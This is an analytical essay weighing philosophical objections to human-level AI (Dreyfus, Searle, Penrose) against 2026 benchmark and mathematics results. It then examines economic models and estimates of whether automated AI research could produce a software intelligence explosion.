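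The physicist Roger Penrose later defended an argument of the same type. According to Chalmers, Penrose holds that no computational machine could emulate human thought, but that the brain is still a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm captures. Chalmers pointed out that people might then build artificial systems that used those processes too. On this view, human-level AI would be possible but would need unusual hardware.

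Deep learning has not changed the logic of either argument, which already depended on the third step decades earlier. But it has ruled out a practical conclusion that readers could easily draw, that computers would be poor at original mathematics, since ordinary digital computers now prove open conjectures.

### Dreyfus on skill and rules

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that philosophers argued about whether robots could fall in love when nobody had shown that a computer could do what a child does. He asked whether programmers could make a digital computer play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns. His argument begins with the computer. A digital computer handles discrete, unambiguous items by definite operations, so to program a task someone has to break it down into explicit rules that apply to such items. People, however,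 do many things by means of three abilities that he thought could not be broken down in this way:

- *Fringe consciousness* is a marginal awareness of the whole situation, which draws a chess player's attention to the interesting part of the board before any counting of moves begins.
- *Essence/accident discrimination* is the ability to tell which features of a problem matter.
- *Ambiguity tolerance* is the ability to make a meaning as precise as the situation requires and no more precise than that.

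A chess program, for instance, needs an explicit definition of "danger", while a human player never has to spell out everything the word depends on. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what attacks it and what defends it, but also on whether the capture would reveal a check, who is ahead and what stage the game has reached. As the programmer refines the definition, it eventually refers to things, such as the possibility of a forced mate, that themselves depend on which pieces are in danger, and the program gets stuck in a loop. A crude definition avoids the loop but makes the program play crudely.

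On this basis, Dreyfus predicted that computers would do well at simple association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and at simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses. He expected them to make only a little progress in complex formal domains such as chess and go. He called everyday informal activity "totally intractable", including the use of natural language and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns.

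Over thirty years later, Dreyfus (1998) was still using children's stories to make the point in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*. In one story, Janet plans to give Jack a kite, but he already has one and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite. A programmer might add the rule that people do not want two things of the same kind, but the rule is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions too, such as a person with too many marbles. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had thought that about 100,000 facts would be enough to give a program common sense.

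A present language model has no difficulty with the kite, although nobody gave it a rule about presents. Similar things happened across the field:

- Neural networks learned from examples to recognise varied and distorted images, a task for which Dreyfus's table of possible programs had the entry "None".
- Networks trained to predict the next word became fluent in natural language without a grammar written by linguists.
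- The common-sense knowledge that programmers had tried to enter by hand came in with the training text.
- Engineers also managed without the scientific theory of intelligence that Paul Allen and Mark Greaves had thought necessary, because training adjusts a network's connections in ways that nobody has to understand beforehand.

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that significant progress on language and pattern recognition must wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". This prediction was wrong, because the networks that made this progress run on digital computers, and every step they take is a discrete and determinate operation. People often conclude that deep learning sidestepped Dreyfus, and Chalmers reads him in this spirit: the brain does not follow symbolic rules, but it may still be a mechanical system that works in some other way, for example as a network. This reading is too kind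 to the 1965 paper, which objected to digital computers and not just to one style of programming.

Dreyfus was right that nobody would ever write down the rules of conduct for everyday life, but he wrongly assumed that a digital computer could work only from rules of that kind. A distinction of Turing's helps to separate the two claims. Turing discussed the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance. He agreed that there is no such set of "rules of conduct", meaning precepts that a person can consciously follow, like stopping at a red light. But he thought there might still be "laws of behaviour", which are laws of nature that govern a body whether or not anyone is aware of them. The arithmetic inside a neural network resembles these laws, because it fixes every output without containing a rule about, say, kites.

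Hubert Dreyfus believed in 2007 that he had won, according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. He did win against the researchers who wanted to write common sense down as symbols.

In 1988, when interest in neural networks was reviving, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart welcomed the possibility, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, that networks would show that intelligent behaviour needs no theory of the world. But they raised a new doubt, about whether networks would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns. An intelligence test that asks for the next number in a series has more than one defensible answer, and people agree on one only because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network that continues the series differently may have learned a different pattern. A designer can rule out unwanted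 patterns in advance, but then the network relies on the designer's good sense, which will not carry over to a new context. The brothers suggested that a network might need the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain to generalise as people do. They thought that learning to do so from its own experience would also require a humanlike body and human needs and emotions.

This prediction was about the method that later succeeded, and it has mostly failed. Language models have no bodies and no human-like childhood, yet their answers fit people's sense of relevance closely enough for ordinary conversation. One explanation is that human writing contains many human judgments about what matters, so a network can learn them from text without living a human life. If so, the brothers were right that a network has to share people's sense of what is appropriate, but wrong about how it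 would have to acquire it.

### The Chinese room

In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied with an imagined oral examination in which a machine defended its choice of words. Asked whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day", the machine answered that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing expected that most people, faced with such answers, would give up the argument from consciousness rather than hold that the only way to know whether something thinks is to be that thing.

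In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) discussed a program that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burned hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story did not mention this. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this position strong AI. He had no objection to what he called weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

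John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, and he identifies the symbols only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside treat one batch as a story, another as questions, and the symbols he hands out as answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running these rules as a program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

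Searle's wider argument has two premises. The first, which he took as an empirical fact, is that certain processes in the brain are sufficient for intentionality, the property by which thoughts are about things. The second, which the Chinese room is meant to show, is that running a program is never sufficient for it. He concluded that the brain does not produce intentionality just by running a program, and that any machine that produced it would need causal powers equal to the brain's. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does.

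A common answer, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he would still not understand Chinese. This is less decisive than Searle thought, because a person may have no access to some process inside his own head, so his failure to understand doesn't settle whether the process amounts to understanding. Searle objected that this reply assumes the right inputs and outputs are enough for understanding, which was the point in dispute, but his opponents can fairly reply that he assumes they are not.

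The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's aim as showing conclusively that digital computers can never understand language or think. His thought experiment starts from a program whose answers nobody can tell from a native speaker's, so it does not predict that computers will never converse well, though readers have often taken it that way. Fluent language models are therefore evidence neither for nor against the argument. They have made it more important in practice, since people now talk every day to machines of the kind Searle had to imagine.

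### The long record of failed forecasts

Many sceptics have pointed to how often enthusiasts have been wrong, which is a simpler argument than the philosophical ones. Dreyfus opened his 1965 paper with Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, who had announced in 1957 that machines already existed "that think, that learn and that create". Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music of real aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

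Two years before the predictions were due, Dreyfus compared them with the record. The chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. A geometry program had proved an elementary theorem about isosceles triangles. An admirer said the greatest mathematicians had missed the proof for 2,000 years, but it went back to Pappus, around the year 300. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years without getting a usable translator. In each area Dreyfus found a striking early success followed by unexpected difficulties. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

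Later forecasters did not do much better. Chalmers's collection of dates includes Yudkowsky's estimate of a singularity by 2021, a date that has passed, and Vinge's estimate that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not ended.

The induction from these failures has some merit. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation whom Dreyfus quotes, explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems without noticing that these were the simplest ones, and that the few left were very hard. Quick early progress in a field is therefore a poor guide to how much work remains, and a forecaster who extends the early trend will give dates that are much too early.

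But the record is evidence about when human-level AI might arrive, though sceptics have often used it to argue that such AI is impossible. Suppose someone knew only that researchers had tried for 70 years to reach human level and had not succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of success at 1 in 72 for the following year and at one half within 71 years. Failure alone would therefore justify expecting a long wait, but not concluding that success will never come. Anyone who also knows what present machines can do has better evidence than the formula uses.

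Simon was badly wrong about timing but largely right about what machines could do. He predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997. Machines have now proved important theorems, nearly seventy years after his prediction. His prediction about psychology has not come true and perhaps never will. Sceptics made mistakes in the other direction. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that computers seemed to be near the limit of what they could do, and that to remain optimistic "borders on self-delusion". Even Chalmers, who was not a sceptic, wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, although simpler forms of the neural networks behind present systems already existed.

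### Puzzle games and open problems in 2026

A sceptic in the 2020s could still argue that deep learning was only a very large memory, so a network would do well on problems that resembled its training data and fail on truly new ones. The AI researcher François Chollet designed a series of tests, called ARC-AGI, to measure the ability to handle new problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

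The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must explore, work out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and plan. People can solve all the games. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI systems scored under 1%. The accompanying paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), attributed the low scores to weaknesses in exploring, revising hypotheses and planning under uncertainty, and called the test the only general one of its type that AI had not yet largely solved.

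| Date (2026) | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best systems at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the foundation's scores for that month. Faisal (2026) also stresses in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the special setup.

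The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it becomes too long. OpenAI had pointed out in July that these two features together tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official ranking had got past the first.

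Of the two setups in the table, the adapted one seems the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. The standard setup treats every company's model alike and shows how much worse a system does when it has to decide for itself what to write down. Even on the standard setup, the score rose from almost nothing to 70% in eight months. The test is meant to reward efficient learning rather than persistence, and ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The comparison is with ordinary people, not experts.

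One objection is that developers train their systems for well-known tests. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper accepts that this happened with earlier versions, whose puzzles had a fixed format. The new version uses interactive games partly to prevent this. Developers outside the largest companies also made progress. In the foundation's 2026 competition on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, the winning score was 91.25%, according to Faisal, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The winning programs are open source and run offline.

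Another objection is that the foundation keeps having to invent new tests, which it says are meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and general intelligence. The gap exists as long as people can devise a task that ordinary people find easy and machines find hard. However, machines now close each new gap very quickly.

In mathematics, machines are held to a much higher standard than the ability of an ordinary person. The interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was also proved with AI in November 2026. These problems had defeated the best specialists for decades or longer. Proving old conjectures is only part of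 a mathematician's work, which also includes deciding what to conjecture. But a proof that nobody had found does seem to count against the belief that computers only recombine what people have already worked out.

### What is still missing

The same systems are surprisingly weak at other tasks. In July, OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, scored so badly on simple puzzle games. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He thinks AI systems are still worse than people at almost everything, and he has no motive to belittle them, since he expects superintelligence by 2030.

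Patel thinks the models are less productive in real jobs because they lack basic abilities to learn. A new editor makes poor choices at first, hears what the employer dislikes, and after some months rarely needs correction. Much of a person's value at work comes from this kind of learning, and what they learn is hard to put into written instructions. His view seems to conflict with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, especially since he says a key difference between people and current AI is that people can quickly master an unfamiliar video game. The conflict is partly due to scale, since the games in the test are small and abstract and a model can keep its whole experience of one in context, while a job lasts for years and nobody marks each decision as right or wrong.

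Reliability is another gap. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, called GPT-6 Astra a genuine advance on the day ARC Prize published its scores, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he denied that the result proved general intelligence. He thought the key unknown was how robust the new abilities were. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, and the best performance in fields where a computer can check the answer. Reports from users gave him some support. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) covered both GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and users' complaints about failures.

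Marcus also claimed vindication. For years he had argued that AI would need explicit symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules in its own shorthand. This was an odd turn in the dispute that Dreyfus began, because the model used symbols and rules but worked them out while playing instead of getting them from a programmer. In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers had named step-by-step problem solving as something that networks did badly.

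Both Marcus and Patel link AI's success to tasks whose results are easy to check. Developers can automatically mark a proof as valid or a game as won, so a model can practise millions of times. Nobody can mark a video edit, a negotiation or a year of management in that way. This would explain much of the unevenness in what models can do, and it suggests that progress on open-ended work will be slower until developers find a substitute for automatic marking. Machines could still learn such work, since people learn it from equally sparse feedback.

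Because of this unevenness, no single day will mark the arrival of human-level AI. Abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who can prove a famous conjecture can also be trusted to learn a routine office job, so an employer can learn a good deal from a few examinations. Abilities are much less closely linked in machines, which pass the human standard in different skills at different times. They passed it in arithmetic in the 1940s and in chess in the 1990s. By late 2026 they had surpassed ordinary people at unfamiliar puzzle games and skilled experts at proving theorems, but they had not matched people across the whole range of human work.

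How far machines seem to be from that last standard depends on whether one counts tasks or jobs. A job usually combines many tasks, and a system that can do nine out of ten of them still cannot do the whole job. Surveyed researchers may have had something like this in mind when they predicted that all occupations would be automated almost seventy years after all tasks were.

### How much of the case against human-level AI remains

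Whether deep learning "mostly weakened" the objections to human-level AI depends on whether one goes by their number or their importance. Lucas's proof and the Chinese room, two of the most famous objections, are as strong or as weak as they were in 1980, but neither gave a good reason to expect that machines would fail at a scientist's or an office worker's job. The objections about language, perception, common sense, originality and novelty did give such a reason. These have lost most of their force, and machines now do what several of them ruled out.

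The remaining doubts are different, because Patel and Marcus describe faults in present systems without arguing that the faults are permanent. Turing's warning about induction applies to anyone who assumes they are, since a list of what machines could not do in March 2026 was out of date by September. It applies equally to enthusiasts, since fast progress on games and proofs is a small sample from which to conclude that machines will learn on the job as quickly. Bar-Hillel's point that the easy problems are solved first also still applies. A sceptic can still reasonably doubt that machines will soon do the whole range of human work, but the claim that they never could is now much harder to defend.

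## The objection that each improvement is harder to find than the last

In Chalmers's series of shrinking gains, the first gain is 10% and each later one is half the one before, so the total levels off about 21% above the starting point. Someone who expects gains to shrink this way can accept that machines will match skilled people at everything and still deny that an explosion would follow.

The outcome depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. If each gain were 90% of the one before, instead of half, intelligence would level off at a little over two and a half times its starting point. If each were 99% of the one before, it would level off at about 17,000 times its starting point. It would pass a hundredfold after 65 generations, compared with 49 if the gains did not shrink at all. A sceptic therefore has to show both that improvements get harder to find and how quickly they do.

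### Turing and the fishing pond

Chalmers doubted that the gains would shrink. He expected a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to lead to so many breakthroughs that the next generation would gain more than 10%. As evidence, he noted that the relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seemed to lead to a large difference in what they designed.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from one moment in history. Sceptics can accept that better designers once produced far better machines, but they deny that this would continue through a long series of self-improvements. Turing also worked when computing was new and easy discoveries remained, so the example comes from the period least likely to reveal diminishing returns.

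Thorstad adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was not obviously small, and Turing's machines probably couldn't design anything. These criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little evidence, though they don't show that it is false.

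Thorstad's own target is the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and gives five reasons to doubt what is supposed to happen next:

- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and growth of this kind would be extraordinary.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
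- Any slow step holds back the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.
- Growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much energy passes through them.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities that have been growing exponentially, such as the number of transistors on a chip.

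He does not think these reasons make an explosion impossible. They put the burden of proof on those who expect one.

Thorstad explains the second reason by comparing research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface are easily fooled and get caught first, which leaves the deeper, shrewder ones. A machine might be a much better angler, but it would be fishing in the same pond. Thorstad allows one exception. Research gets harder for people partly because they must learn more and more before they can add to what is known, and machines are good at storing knowledge.

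To support his fifth reason, he points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which few people would believe they have. He also cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means about a hundred to one. So when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers had warned that a change of scale could make growth look proportionate or diminishing. Economists avoid much of this problem by asking how much research an improvement takes and how much further research it makes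 possible.

### Eighteen times the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), provides the best evidence that ideas get harder to find. The paper treats a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep improving a technology by the same percentage every year.

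"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity, the amount of progress per researcher, was falling in almost every area it examined. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not risen. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

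Thorstad uses Moore's law as a prime example of diminishing returns, but the figures can also support the other side. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. This ratio is the returns to research effort, or *r*. For the American economy, *r* was only about 0.3.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | Approximate *r* |
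|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 5 |
| Sales of US listed companies, three decades | 11.1% | 0.9 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 0.3 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The values of *r* are derived from Bloom and colleagues' estimates of how strongly returns diminish. Among the fields in their summary where research was getting less productive, chips had the weakest diminishing returns. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew so quickly, and effort grew because better chips were so valuable. Research productivity can therefore fall a lot even when *r* is high.

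The chip figures do undermine one well-known argument for an explosion. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that a roughly constant research effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If so, improvements must have been getting easier to find, and machines that did their own research would improve faster and faster. In the version Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. But as Thorstad points out, the effort was not constant, and hardware was getting harder to improve.

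Research sometimes becomes more productive before it becomes less so. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. Ideas in a young field may get easier to find before they get harder, so this could happen in AI research too.

None of these histories is direct evidence of what would happen in an intelligence explosion, because AI systems could eventually do AI research themselves, unlike a product such as corn, which people have to improve.

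### How progress can accelerate while ideas get harder to find

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) gives a simple example of why diminishing returns alone do not prevent acceleration. In the example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to make the software twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers.

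Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, three times as many as before. Two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers then at work need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, or 50% more than the first. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, the pace stays constant.

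Chan and colleagues express the same idea in an equation that economists often use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of the extra work is wasted, for instance because people duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

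(1/A) · dA/dt = A^(−β) · E^λ

While people do the research, this rate stays constant only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β. A must then double λ/β times each time E doubles, so *r* = λ/β. Researchers can therefore try to estimate *r* from the history of AI, before machines do all the research.

Full automation links E to A. If engineers halve the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives:

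(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so it divides the time needed for the next doubling by the same number.

### Seventeen months or seventy-five

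To see how fast this could go, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of historical estimates for three areas of AI. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before.

The table compares this calculation with two others that start at the same pace. In one, *r* is exactly 1. In the other, λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

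| Doubling of software quality | *r* ≈ 1.4 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine together | 17 months | 40.5 months | 75 months |

With the values that Chan and colleagues use, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months as it is today, which would be an intelligence explosion. With an *r* of 0.8, the software also becomes 512 times as good, but this takes more than six years, and by the end progress is only a third as fast as at the start. Modest changes in λ and β, well within the present uncertainty, are enough to produce one outcome instead of the other.

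*r* determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. If Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β were both half as large, *r* would be the same, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. Software would first have to become about 130,000 times as good, which is 17 doublings, so there would be more opportunity for something to go wrong.

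There is some reason to expect a λ lower than 1.40. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by about 2.6. This would be surprising, since Chan and colleagues themselves expect additional researchers to duplicate work and to have trouble dividing up the most valuable projects. The estimate may be high because something else was also helping the researchers.

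The 17 months could also be too long. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, but full automation might bring a sudden jump in the number of researchers before the feedback had any effect. Forethought suggests that software might then double every month or two from the start.

### Whether copies count as researchers

The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is also doubtful. It is most natural when better software lets the same hardware run more copies, because doubling the number of copies doubles the number of workers. When better software instead makes the system more capable, nobody knows how many ordinary researchers the improvement is worth. Chan and colleagues call their assumption about this case potentially questionable.

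Even with cheaper copies, the assumption is open to dispute. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the explosion hypothesis that Davidson co-wrote, a critic objected that running two AI systems is not like hiring two researchers, because the systems are identical while each new person brings different ideas and training.

Davidson's co-author answered by imagining that a company could duplicate a talented researcher called Ava. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones, as engineers do now. If the company instead hired more people from a limited pool, each recruit would likely be less talented than the last. The critic accepted that a couple of extra Avas would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns as their number grew. A company staffed only by copies of Ava would share all her blind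 spots and become a "literal groupthink factory", whereas science often advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement.

Suppose that doubling the number of copies less than doubles effective research labour. In the equation, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, progress still accelerates if each doubling of copies adds more than about 65% to effective labour, and slows down if it adds less. The critic's objection could therefore prevent an explosion even if extra copies still added substantially to research labour. Developers might reduce the problem by training systems in different ways, although this would use computing power that could otherwise run more copies.

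### Estimates of *r* for AI

The averages in the 17-month calculation come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which compares the growth of research effort with the improvement of algorithms in computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. Its central estimates of *r* for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold.

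The estimates are very uncertain, however. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two include values below 1 and the third only just excludes them. Chan and colleagues say the results "suggest radical acceleration after full automation", provided that *r* stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears. It would be equally fair to say the results are compatible with a slowdown in two of the three areas.

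Forethought reports earlier estimates by the research group Epoch AI that vary just as widely. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs. For two older kinds of algorithm, they were 1.1 for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. Even without statistical error, no single *r* would describe software in general.

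Great success in a field is not evidence of a high *r*. Chess programs went from losing to beginners to beating the world champion, but the estimate suggests that their algorithms improved too slowly, relative to the effort, to have sustained an explosion.

### Computing power grew at the same time

The most serious problem with the estimates is that researchers' computing power grew during the years the estimates cover. An explosion driven by software alone would have a roughly fixed stock of chips. If growing computing power made many of the past discoveries possible, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and the true *r* is lower.

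Suppose a field doubles both its researchers and its computing power, and its software becomes 2.6 times as good over the same period. That is 1.4 doublings, so the field seems to have an *r* of 1.4. But if the extra computing power was responsible for half of these doublings, *r* for labour alone is only 0.7. The two explanations are hard to distinguish from the historical record, because researchers and computing power increased together.

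Growing computing power can also exaggerate progress in another way, because some improvements are valuable only on a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when they use little. Each increase in scale may therefore have given researchers new improvements that were easy to find.

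Davidson gives an example of how large the effect might be. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of image recognition doubled every nine months. OpenAI held performance fixed, which removes the benefit of moving to larger scales, and found a doubling time of 16 months. If the research effort was the same, replacing nine months with 16 would reduce the estimate of *r* for image recognition from 1.4 to about 0.8. This correction is rough because the two studies covered different years, but it would change the predicted acceleration into a slowdown.

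Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only the main phase of training and ignore later improvements, such as additional training for particular tasks or better tools. According to Forethought, one such improvement often raises performance in its area as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. The estimates also measure how little computation a system needs to reach a given level of ability, so they may miss the value of new abilities. Chan and colleagues remark that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

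Some errors could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. This leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrowed, but a wider count would include many people who contributed nothing. Miscounting affects *r* only if the numbers of included and excluded researchers grew at different rates. The estimates also mostly concern the cost of training a system, whereas the argument depends on the cost of running one, which limits how many AI researchers a company can employ.

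Eth and Davidson tried to combine these considerations for Forethought. From the historical record, with an allowance for later improvements and new abilities, they estimated an *r* of about 1 to 4. They then lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 because the stock of chips would be fixed. The adjustments are judgments rather than measurements. Because the final range runs from half the threshold of 1 to twice it, these figures make it roughly as likely as not that software alone could sustain an explosion.

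Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. More historical data of the same kind would not help much while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power keep growing together. An experiment that held computing power fixed and measured how much faster a larger research team makes progress would be more informative.

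### How long the acceleration could last

Even if *r* is above 1 when machines take over the research, it can't stay there forever. Software running on a fixed number of chips must have some limit to how good it can get, and *r* has to fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. With Chan and colleagues' values, the equation predicts infinitely good software after about 19 months, which shows only that the equation eventually stops applying.

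Thorstad's best illustration is a forecast about the human population. For much of the twentieth century, the population grew exponentially or faster. According to a well-known 1960 paper, it would become infinite in 2026 if the trend continued. Instead growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. People in 1960 had good data on the current growth rate but could not tell from it when growth would slow.

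How much this matters for AI depends on how far away the limit is. The 17-month calculation requires software to become about 500 times as good. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before reaching effective limits. If that is right, the limits are too distant to prevent a tenfold acceleration, though *r* could still fall below 1 long before then. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows where the limits are.

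Eth and Davidson expect plenty of room for improvement because they think people are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. They also expect that training the first AI systems that can do all AI research will take far more computation than a person's brain uses while growing up. This suggests that training could become much more efficient, although it doesn't show how hard the improvements would be to find.

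The equation also leaves out any minimum time a round of improvement must take. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that progress cannot head towards infinity at a definite date unless the time each round takes rapidly approaches zero. But an intelligence explosion needs only faster-than-exponential growth, which does not have to head towards infinity at a definite date.

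### Extreme and moderate explosions

Much of the disagreement about diminishing returns depends on how large an explosion people have in mind. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His argument is strongest against this claim because small losses at each step add up over so many steps. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge.

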